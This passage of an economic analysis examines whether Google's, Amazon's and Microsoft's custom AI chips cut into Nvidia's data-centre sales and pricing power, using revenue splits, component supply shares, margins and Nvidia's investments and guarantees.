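Sales to hyperscalers therefore grew by 71% in the year to October 2026 (60.1/35.1 ≈ 1.71), while sales to the other customers grew by 195%. Hyperscalers' share of the total fell from 69% to 56%. The summary also gives 195% growth for the other customers, which confirms that it uses the restated figures.

Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose sharply in the second half of 2025 and then returned to its earlier level, so it does not show a steady move away from Nvidia. The share was 57% six months before October 2025, almost the same as in October 2026. Measuring the change from October 2025 is misleading because that quarter had the highest share in the table.

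The quarter to April 2026 looks worse for Nvidia, but the slowdown in its sales to hyperscalers depends heavily on how it classified one customer. In May 2026, Nvidia reported that sales to hyperscalers had grown by 12% from the previous quarter and sales to others by 31%. In August it moved one company, which it did not name, into the hyperscaler group because the company's business model had changed. In the revised figures, sales to hyperscalers grew by only 2% and sales to others by 60%. The quarter was also the first full one after the launch of Maia 200, and Amazon was starting to ship Trainium3.

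The difference between the two versions suggests that this company bought $8.4 billion of hardware in the quarter to January 2026 and $5.2 billion in the next. Most of the apparent slowdown therefore came from this one buyer. Benzinga (2026) reported that the investor Gene Munster linked the change to SpaceX, which he estimated provided about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April. But $5.2 billion is about 6% of that quarter's revenue, so either the company was not SpaceX or Munster's estimate was too low.

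In early 2026, readers had only NVIDIA's statement that hyperscalers provided "slightly over 50%" of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January, and that other customers had led its growth. The first version later put the hyperscalers' share for that quarter at 54%, and the restated version put it at 68%. A change of a few percentage points in their share is therefore weak evidence about custom chips.

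Hyperscalers also use some of the chips that Nvidia sells to other customers. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counts those GPUs as sales to the neoclouds, so hyperscalers were using more Nvidia chips than they bought themselves.

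### More money or more chips?

Nvidia's revenue can grow faster than the amount of computing hardware it sells. The company said it earned about $25 billion for each gigawatt of data centre with its Grace Blackwell systems and about $40 billion with their successor, Vera Rubin, partly because it supplies more of the equipment. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin provided about $20 billion of sales in the quarter to October 2026, or 19% of data-centre revenue.

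If the rest came from Grace Blackwell systems, average revenue per gigawatt was about $27 billion, 7% or 8% more than a year earlier. Hyperscalers' purchases would then have grown by nearly 60% in gigawatts, compared with 71% in dollars. This assumes that they bought the same mix of systems as Nvidia's other customers, but their purchases would still have grown with a different mix.

Nvidia also kept roughly the same share of the hyperscalers' budgets. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) put American hyperscalers' capital spending at $121 billion for the quarter, of which Nvidia's $35.1 billion would be 29%. Kress expected the top five to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, or about $200 billion a quarter on average. Nvidia's $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026 would be 30% of that. The true share was probably lower, since spending was rising through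 the year and Nvidia's hyperscaler group includes at least one more company. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that custom chips had taken a large part of Nvidia's share.

### How many sales could custom chips have replaced?

Nvidia's GPUs could have done the work that TPUs and Trainium do, so the computing power of these custom chips gives an upper limit on the sales Nvidia lost to them. Google and Amazon added about 3.6 million H100-equivalents of custom chips in 2025. At the B300's price of $17,000 per H100-equivalent, the same computing power from Nvidia would have cost about $61 billion, or 31% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year.

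But Google and Amazon would not have bought as much computing power at about 3.6 times the cost. If they had spent the same money on GPUs instead, Nvidia would have gained about $17 billion, or 9% of its data-centre revenue. Custom chips therefore probably took between $17 billion and $61 billion of demand from Nvidia in 2025.

Google's preference for its own chips, called TPUs, is stronger evidence for replacement than these totals. An industry analyst, whom Epoch AI quotes without naming, claimed that TPUs were better for Google to deploy, but that it had to buy many GPUs because it didn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres. If so, Google would replace some of its Nvidia purchases once it could get more TPUs.

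Google would still need some GPUs, because Nvidia's chips remain the most popular choice among customers who rent AI computing, many of whom have software written for CUDA. A cloud company that stopped offering GPUs would risk losing those customers to a rival. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by November 2026, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Google was therefore still installing Nvidia's newest systems in the year it sharply increased its TPU output.

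Amazon was also still buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that AWS would deploy an additional 2 million of its GPUs over about two years. In the year to April 2026, Amazon had received more than 2.1 million AI chips, over half of them Trainium, so it probably received at most about a million Nvidia GPUs. The new agreement alone adds about a million a year, and newer GPUs are much more powerful. Amazon therefore wasn't buying fewer GPUs than before, although Trainium had let it avoid buying even more.

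### Could Nvidia have made more chips?

Demand that moves to custom chips reduces Nvidia's sales only if Nvidia could otherwise have met it:

$$\text{Nvidia's sales} = \min(D - R,\; K)$$

Here $D$ is what demand for Nvidia's chips would be if no customer had its own, $R$ is the part of that demand that custom chips replace, and $K$ is the amount Nvidia can make. As long as $D - R$ is larger than $K$, Nvidia sells everything it makes, and a GPU that Google doesn't buy goes to another customer.

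Nvidia's statements fit this description. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "cloud GPUs are sold out". In August 2026 Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's sales doubling in the financial year ending in January 2028, but she expected growth of only about 70% because Nvidia could not get enough supply.

Suppose that Nvidia sells 100 units this year, and that next year its customers want 200 but it can make only 170. Customers could then move another 30 units of demand, or 15% of the total, to custom chips without reducing Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2027 should be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast for the last quarter, so those 30 units, equal to 30% of this year's sales, would be worth about $127 billion.

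This gap is probably overstated, because Nvidia has an interest in reporting high demand and buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need. The gap also applies to 2027, and the evidence for early 2026 is less precise. Customers then were short of Blackwell chips in particular, not of every Nvidia chip. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, an older model, at the end of 2025. Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once it had permission. That stock equals nearly 25% of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of the year.

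Nvidia also helped create some of the demand outside the hyperscalers. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It guaranteed some neoclouds a minimum income from part of their capacity, which helped them borrow to build data centres. It expected AI developers that relied on its financial support to account for roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds to prevent a few powerful buyers from dominating the market.

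The 195% growth in sales to other customers is therefore not fully independent evidence that Nvidia could easily replace a hyperscaler's order. If lenders or Nvidia became less willing to support these buyers, $D$ would fall, and Nvidia could begin to lose sales to custom chips. But sales to hyperscalers, most of which could pay for their chips without Nvidia's help, were also growing quickly. In the quarter to October 2026, sales to hyperscalers rose 23% from the previous quarter, compared with 18% for other customers.

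### Competition for wafers, packaging and memory

Custom chips can also reduce Nvidia's sales by using components that Nvidia needs, which lowers $K$. All the main chip designers depend on TSMC for packaging and wafers (the silicon discs on which it prints the chips), and on the same three makers of HBM. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component the designers used in 2025.

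| Component | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 7% | Under 3% with AMD and Amazon | See Google | See Google | 10% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 59% | 13% | 9% | About 7% | 87% |
| HBM, by value | 69% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 90% |

Wafers were the least likely of these components to limit AI chip production in 2025. The four designers used only a tenth of the supply of advanced wafers, and Apple probably took more of TSMC's newest 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

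Packaging limited chip supply the most at the start of the year, when the four designers used about 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later, and the share the four designers used fell to 84% in the last quarter.

If Google had made fewer TPUs in 2025, TSMC could not simply have used the same packaging capacity to produce more of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Blackwells need CoWoS-L, a newer form of packaging that stayed scarce, while TPUs and Trainium chips used the older CoWoS-S. In mid-2025, the industry reported growing stocks of chips packaged with CoWoS-S.

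HBM became scarce as packaging became easier to get. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's supply in 2024, 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. One of the main reasons was Nvidia's move to chips with more memory. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in an H100, and Nvidia's spending on HBM rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion in a year. American export controls eased the shortage for American companies by reducing China's purchases. By late 2025, almost any extra HBM for one of the four designers meant less for another.

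Google and Amazon together used 14% of the HBM supply in 2025, a fifth as much as Nvidia. If Nvidia had received all their memory in the two quarters to January 2026, when HBM was scarcest, and had turned it into chips at its usual rate, its data-centre revenue would have been roughly 20%, or $23 billion, higher. This is an upper limit, because Nvidia would also have needed more CoWoS-L packaging, and some of the memory was the wrong type for Blackwell.

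Nvidia got most of the scarce components. Its share of advanced packaging rose from 53% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and its share of HBM rose from 46% to 69%. Google's use of advanced packaging also grew, from 51,000 wafers to 81,000, but Nvidia's doubled to 377,000, so Google's share fell from about 15% to 13%. Shortages seem to have limited custom chips at least as much as competition from those chips limited Nvidia.

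TPU output in 2026 gives some support to this view. Epoch AI cites analysts' forecasts of more than 4 million TPUs for the year. It estimated that Google received 441,000 in the first quarter, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000. According to its later figures, Broadcom shipped about 485,000 in the second quarter and 800,000 in the third, bringing the nine-month total to about 1.7 million. To reach 4 million, Google would have had to receive about 2.3 million more in the last quarter, including any from MediaTek.

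It isn't clear why TPU output was so far below those forecasts. The forecasts may have been too high. Google was also switching from the TPU v6e to the much more powerful TPU v7, so it needed fewer chips for the same computing power. But the analyst's remark that Google could not get enough TPUs suggests it would have taken more if its suppliers could have made them. A shortage of packaging or memory is a plausible cause, though the estimates do not establish either.

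### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia has reserved much of the future supply of these components. At the end of January 2026, it had committed to buy $95.2 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, according to NVIDIA. Its supply commitments rose to $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October. Shilov puts the total at $540 billion, including Nvidia's commitments to customers.

| Date | Supply commitments | Cost of goods sold in the latest quarter | Commitments divided by quarterly cost |
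|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $95 billion | $17 billion | 5.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29 billion | 13.4 |

At Nvidia's current costs, the commitments would have covered about a year and a half of production in January and more than three years in October. Nvidia will use the supply sooner if it keeps growing, and part of the increase reflects much higher memory prices. Kress said most of the commitments fell within the first three years and that Nvidia needed them for Vera Rubin.

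These orders are better evidence of Nvidia's expectations than its statements about demand, because Nvidia will lose money on them if demand falls short. They also make it harder for the large cloud companies to switch quickly to their own chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can design better accelerators, but they still need memory and packaging from suppliers that have already promised much of their output to Nvidia.

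The commitments now pose a much larger risk to Nvidia than they did in early 2026. If hyperscalers obtain enough components to replace GPUs on a large scale, or if AI spending slows, Nvidia will still have to pay for most of what it has ordered. It will then have to find other buyers for the chips or lower its prices.

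## Did custom chips weaken Nvidia's pricing power?

There was no clear sign by early 2026 that custom chips had weakened Nvidia's pricing power. Nvidia's gross margin rose to 75.0% in the quarter that ended the day before Microsoft launched Maia 200, and it stayed within 0.2 percentage points of that level until October. Nvidia has since arranged price increases that take effect in early 2027. But it also helped some AI developers that could use rival chips, mainly through share purchases and guarantees, and part of that help may have worked as a discount.

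A seller that is losing pricing power usually has to accept a lower margin or charge less for the same product. It may give discounts only to the buyers who could buy elsewhere. It may also keep its list price and offer something else, such as easier credit, an investment in the customer or earlier delivery. Such non-price concessions can be large without affecting the gross margin.

### Gross margins since early 2025

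The table's figures for the quarters ending in April and July 2025 come from NVIDIA (2025), and the rest come from the company's later results. The forecast comes from its November 2026 announcement, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reprints.

| Quarter to | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 60.5% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% |
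| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 75.0% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | About $130 billion | 71–72% |

NVIDIA (2026) reported a margin of 71.1% for the year to January 2026, down from 75.0% the year before. Most of that fall came from the quarter to April 2025, when Nvidia wrote down the value of chips it had made for China. The other three quarters had a combined margin of 73.8%. If the first quarter had matched them, the year's margin would have been about 2.7 points higher, so the write-down explains at most that much of the 3.9-point fall.

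Competition probably did not cause the other 1.2 points. The margin had already slipped to 73.0% in the quarter to January 2025, when Nvidia was starting to sell Blackwell, and new products often cost more to make at first. The margin then recovered during 2025, while Google was sharply increasing its output of TPUs.

A steady company-wide margin can still hide a large discount to one buyer. Suppose Nvidia sells hardware for $100 that cost it $25.

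| Discount | Share of sales that gets it | Resulting gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.0% |
| 30% | 12% (roughly Meta's share in 2025) | 74.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 73.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 100% | 64.3% |

Because Nvidia's costs were rising, its 2026 margins rule out a general price cut of 10%. But a 30% discount for one customer of Meta's size would have lowered the margin by less than a percentage point, which a change in product mix could easily offset.

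### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

Nvidia blames memory prices for its forecast margin of 71% to 72%. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that input costs were rising and said Nvidia was working to hold its margin "in the mid-seventies", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia held it there for almost a year. In August 2026, on the call about its July results, Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia had expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that the margin would recover to between 72% and 73% in the year to January 2028, once price increases took effect in that year's first quarter.

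The size of the expected fall fits this explanation. If prices stay the same, a drop in margin from 75% to 71.5% means that hardware selling for $100 costs Nvidia $28.50 instead of $25, a 14% increase. Memory makes up about 45% of the cost of a B200, so a 31% rise in memory prices would be enough to cause this. Nvidia would have to cut all its prices by 12% to produce the same fall, which makes little sense for a company that cannot meet its orders. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* also attributes the lower forecast to memory.

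Nvidia's new product, Vera Rubin, also had a small effect on its margin. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that Nvidia attributed the 0.2-point dip in the quarter ending in October to the early stages of Vera Rubin production. Nvidia had forecast a margin of about 74% for that quarter and achieved 74.8%, so its forecast for the next quarter may also prove too low.

The planned recovery gives a clue to how much of the extra cost Nvidia is passing on.

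| Situation | Price | Cost | Profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase in memory prices | $100 | $25 | $75 | 75% |
| Cost rises, price unchanged | $100 | $28.50 | $71.50 | 71.5% |
| Price rises by the same $3.50 | $103.50 | $28.50 | $75 | 72.5% |
| Price rises enough to restore the margin | $114 | $28.50 | $85.50 | 75% |

The second and third rows match Nvidia's forecasts for the quarter to January 2027 and for the following year. On these numbers, Nvidia expects to pass its whole cost increase on to customers and keep its profit per unit the same, but not to earn its usual markup on the more expensive memory. If memory prices rise further, as Kress predicted, Nvidia will have to raise its prices by more than $3.50.

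A company under strong pressure from rivals would have had to absorb some of the cost. Still, Nvidia chose not to restore its full margin even though customers wanted more than it could make. It may have feared that larger price increases would push customers towards their own chips, or it may have agreed some prices in advance.

### What customers pay for GPUs

By the estimates given earlier, a B300 costs about 16% more than a B200. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data centre, a broader measure, rose from about $18 billion with Hopper, the H100's generation, to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August that the total cost of a one-gigawatt data centre had risen from about $30 billion five years earlier to $60 billion. If his round numbers are right, Nvidia's share of that cost rose from 60% to 67%.

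This increase comes partly from selling more components. The Vera Rubin figure includes Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, several kinds of networking and a new inference chip, some of which customers used to buy elsewhere. The systems also do far more work. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin lowers the cost of a token 35-fold compared with the B300 generation, while in February it had claimed a reduction of up to tenfold compared with Blackwell. Even if the true gain is closer to the earlier figure, customers pay much less for each unit of work while Nvidia earns more from each building.

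In August the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported, in *AI万亿芯片市场爆发 英伟达面临云巨头自研围堵* (2026), that the price of servers with Nvidia's AI chips had risen by more than 15%, and that this gave customers a stronger reason to depend less on Nvidia. Servers also contain memory and other parts that Nvidia doesn't make, so Nvidia may not have raised its own prices by that much. If Nvidia did raise them by 15%, and its margin came to 72.5%, its costs must have risen by about 26%. Shilov wrote in November that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following year.

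Rents for GPUs also rose. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress had become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation in November 2026. 王 and 谭 report that she said on that month's results call that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. Old computing equipment normally becomes cheaper to rent as newer models appear. Kress also said that the price of a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May, and argued that cheaper tokens had increased use so much that demand for GPUs rose.

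Kress chose these examples to impress investors, and "up to twice" describes only the most expensive renewals. The examples are also weak evidence about rents in early 2026, because the B300's increase covers the whole period since its launch. But rents could hardly have risen this much if most customers could have switched to a TPU or Trainium.

Higher rents first benefited the cloud companies that already owned GPUs. When rents rise much faster than purchase prices, buyers would usually be willing to pay more for new GPUs than Nvidia asks. Nvidia could therefore probably have charged more in 2026.

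### Did the threat of TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

The strongest evidence that Nvidia made hidden concessions comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues argued in November 2025 that AI developers could save money on GPUs by buying TPUs, or merely by being able to buy them. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30% on Nvidia* describes the saving as a discount of roughly 30% on OpenAI's Nvidia fleet, which OpenAI won by credibly threatening to switch.

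Patel explained the 30% differently in an interview a few days later. According to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), he linked it to equity. The digest mistakenly describes OpenAI as owning part of Nvidia, when Nvidia was investing in OpenAI. On this account, Nvidia bought OpenAI's shares instead of charging it less per chip, and OpenAI could spend the money on GPUs.

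Whether that is a discount depends on what the shares were worth. If Nvidia pays $I$ for shares with a fair value of $V$, and the customer buys hardware for $H$, the effective discount is

$$d = \frac{I - V}{H}$$

Suppose OpenAI buys $100 of Nvidia hardware and Nvidia pays $30 for OpenAI shares. If the shares are worth $30, the discount is zero, because OpenAI has paid full price for the hardware and sold its shares for what they are worth. If they are worth $20, the discount is 10%. It reaches 30% only if the shares are worthless. The 30% is therefore best understood as the portion of OpenAI's hardware bill that Nvidia's money could cover, and the true saving was probably much smaller.

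OpenAI may still have benefited from a fair price. A young company with huge losses can struggle to raise tens of billions of dollars, and another investor might have demanded a larger stake for the same money.

The threat was credible. SemiAnalysis later tested TPUs and often found them cheaper to run than Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI went on to order Trainium capacity and chips of its own design, but it also expanded its commitments to Nvidia to about 12 gigawatts by August 2026.

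It is harder to show that the threat was why Nvidia invested. Nvidia has also supported neoclouds, which are unlikely to switch, so it must have had reasons beyond keeping customers away from TPUs. Lack of credit better explains its support for both AI developers and neoclouds. Kress said the leading AI developers were growing faster than their finances could support and lacked the credit ratings to build data centres on their own.

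According to TBPN Digest, Patel said Meta could not make a similar arrangement with Nvidia because it is a public company, and that this was a main reason it was seriously considering TPUs. Anyone can buy Meta's shares on the stock market, so an investment by Nvidia at the market price would do little for Meta, and any concession would have to come through lower chip prices.

In February 2026, three months after reports of Meta's talks with Google, Nvidia announced that Meta had agreed to deploy millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs over several years. The companies did not publish the price. Meta may have used Google's offer to negotiate a lower one, and by the earlier calculation, even a 30% discount would have had little effect on Nvidia's margin.

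Kress said in November 2026 that Nvidia charges its customers the same price. She was answering a question about which customers get scarce chips first, so she may not have been ruling out discounts for large orders. Analysts generally assume that hyperscalers get such discounts.

Few companies could make this kind of threat. Patel put the outside market for TPUs at about ten sophisticated customers, partly because the chips need specially built infrastructure, including racks three times the standard width. But a handful of hyperscalers provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so ten customers with a real alternative could affect the price of a large part of what it sells.

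### Nvidia's investments in AI developers

Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on shares in private companies in the year to January 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before. It spent $12.8 billion of this in the last quarter of that year. By August 2026 it had put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI developers alone.

If all the shares Nvidia bought in the quarter to January 2026 were worthless, the purchases would amount to a $12.8 billion discount, the largest they could represent. Cutting prices by that amount instead would have lowered Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter from 75.0% to 69.2%. That would be a real loss of pricing power, though Nvidia would still have been charging more than three times its costs.

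The shares did have value, however, and Nvidia recorded gains of $8.9 billion that year on its holdings in private and listed companies. The price of a private company often depends on what later investors pay, and they may have paid more for OpenAI and Anthropic partly because Nvidia had backed them. Even so, there is no sign that Nvidia overpaid for its shares.

The same $50 billion of investments is larger relative to the sales it supports. Morningstar put Nvidia's total revenue for the year to January 2028 at close to $700 billion, based on the August forecast. Nvidia expected a quarter of its revenue to come from developers it backs financially, which would be about $175 billion. The investments equal 29% of that, very near Patel's figure for OpenAI. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the percentage falls if the investments also support purchases in later years.

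Nvidia's agreement with Anthropic and Microsoft is the clearest case of an investment aimed at a customer of rival chips. Anthropic had trained and run Claude largely on Trainium and TPUs. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to expand its use of Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia would fund Anthropic, Anthropic would pay Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft would pay Nvidia for the chips. According to VectorShift's summary, Huang told analysts that month that this was Anthropic's first time on Nvidia, but Anthropic had already listed Nvidia's GPUs among the chips it used.

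For Nvidia, investing in Anthropic had advantages over giving Microsoft a discount. Microsoft was the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips and would have bought most of them anyway, so a discount would have reduced Nvidia's revenue from every chip it sold to Microsoft. The investment went to a company that was still deciding which chips to use, and it left GPU prices unchanged for everybody else.

When an analyst asked in August 2026 why Nvidia was funding OpenAI and Anthropic while both were designing their own chips, Huang gave a financial reason, calling them once-in-a-generation opportunities and saying his only regret was not investing more and sooner. He argued that most custom chips were for inference in one cloud or one service, while customers could use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work and in any data centre. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to remain customers for a very long time.

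### Credit, guarantees and delivery dates

Nvidia also gave some customers more time to pay. At the end of January 2026, its customers owed it about 51 days' worth of sales. By July this had risen to 60 days, and Nvidia attributed the increase to longer payment terms for large orders from certain customers with strong credit. At an interest rate of 6%, nine extra days are worth about 0.15% of the price, and six extra months would be worth about 3%. Payment terms therefore can't have been an important discount for most buyers.

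The guarantees are much larger. The biggest supports a campus in Ohio where SB Energy, part of SoftBank, plans nine buildings for OpenAI with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. 王 and 谭 report that Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion. It takes effect one building at a time, starting in the year ending January 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent over 20 years. Nvidia has also promised to back nearly two gigawatts of capacity for another developer.

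The $105 billion is what Nvidia could lose if OpenAI failed to pay, so the guarantee is worth far less than that to OpenAI. Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's TPUs, which lowered the interest rate on the debt by at most 2.75 percentage points, gives a rough idea of the value. If Nvidia's exposure falls steadily from $105 billion to zero over 20 years, it averages about $52 billion, and saving 2.75% on that is worth $1.4 billion a year, or $29 billion in total. Filling the campus once with equipment at Vera Rubin's $40 billion per gigawatt would bring Nvidia $170 billion. The guarantee would be worth about 17% of that sale, or about 4% of all sales over the 20 years if OpenAI replaced the equipment every five years and bought from Nvidia each time.

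The campus will host only Nvidia's computing equipment, so OpenAI will have to buy from Nvidia there. This condition makes the guarantee look more like a response to competition, because OpenAI was about to receive its own inference chip and won't be able to use it at this very large site.

A guarantee is a discount only if Nvidia charges less for the risk than an independent lender would. Kress said she knew some people would call the arrangements circular financing, but she disagreed. She cited the developers' fast-growing demand and the returns on Nvidia's shares, and argued that the risk was limited because Nvidia could move the equipment to other customers.

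That last argument is weakest if demand for AI falls. OpenAI would then be most likely to miss its payments, and other customers would want fewer GPUs too. Nvidia could lose money on its shares, its guarantees and its new sales at the same time.

Google and Broadcom gave similar guarantees so that Anthropic could lease TPUs. Large AI developers could therefore compare suppliers on credit as well as chips, and Nvidia would have lost business if it had offered no credit. Some of this support would probably have existed without TPUs, because developers needed far more equipment than they could pay for. Nvidia's arrangements with neoclouds are less generous than they look, because Nvidia receives a share of their revenue above the minimum it guarantees.

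Earlier delivery can be worth more to a customer than any of these terms. According to Kress, a one-gigawatt AI data centre might earn nearly $50 billion a year, so opening it three months sooner could bring in more than $10 billion, about a quarter of the price of the Nvidia equipment inside. She said Nvidia ships first to customers whose buildings are ready and projects are funded. If Nvidia ever gave delivery priority to a customer considering TPUs, the benefit would not appear in Nvidia's prices or margin.

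### How Nvidia changed its products

Nvidia's first large hardware response came just before Maia 200. In the quarter ending in January 2026, it paid $13 billion to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designed inference chips. The payment was equal to about 70% of Nvidia's total research and development spending that year.

By August 2026 the first product, a rack called Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. Nvidia said it produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative in a test by Artificial Analysis. But Huang said it handles much less work in total and each token costs more, so it suits services that can charge extra for very fast replies. He expected most data centres to use only Vera Rubin. TPU v7 had its largest cost advantage when each chip served many users at modest speeds. The Groq chips therefore compete mainly with fast inference specialists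 such as Cerebras, and do little to counter Google's lower prices.

Nvidia also began to open its systems to other companies' chips. NVLink, the fast connection that lets the GPUs in a rack work together, is one of the main reasons to buy a whole rack from Nvidia. A version called NVLink Fusion lets customers connect their own accelerators to Nvidia's equipment, so Nvidia can still sell the network and other parts of the rack to a customer that designs its own chip. In November 2026 TechPowerUp listed a partnership to offer NVLink Fusion with MediaTek, which is also one of Google's partners for the TPU.

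NVLink Fusion is a concession by Nvidia because it makes custom chips easier to use. Nvidia also benefits, because customers who build data centres around its racks can switch back to its GPUs later.

According to the same announcement, Nvidia was working with Anthropic's engineers to adapt its future designs to Anthropic's models. Anthropic gets some of the benefit of a custom chip without paying to design one, and it can ask for this because Google and Amazon already offer the same.

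### What Nvidia would have charged without custom chips

Nvidia's gross margin was 75.0% in the year to January 2025 and about the same for most of 2026. Demand for AI computing grew enormously between those dates, which in a shortage should have let Nvidia raise its margin. Competition from custom chips may have kept the margin from rising.

Nobody can observe the prices of a world without custom chips, but a simple model gives an idea of the range. Nvidia shipped 8.9 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Google and Amazon received 3.6 million of their own. Suppose that without custom chips Nvidia could not have made any more, and that its price rose until demand fell to what was available. The result depends on the elasticity of demand $e$, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%:

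$$\frac{\text{price without custom chips}}{\text{actual price}} = \left(\frac{8.9 + 3.6}{8.9}\right)^{1/e}$$

| Elasticity | Increase in price | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 82% |
| 2 | 18% | 79% |
| 4 | 9% | 77% |

In this model, Nvidia's margin would have been two to seven percentage points higher without custom chips, even though its reported margin never fell. The estimates are probably too high, because Google and Amazon would not have wanted all 3.6 million units at Nvidia's prices, and Nvidia could have used some of the memory that went into their chips to make more chips of its own.

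The model also assumes that Nvidia charges as much as the market will bear, which the rise in GPU rental prices makes doubtful. If Nvidia had kept its prices steady without TPUs and Trainium, companies that already owned GPUs would have collected most of the difference by charging more to rent them out. Custom chips would then have saved money mainly for customers who rent computing power, at the expense of cloud companies more than Nvidia.
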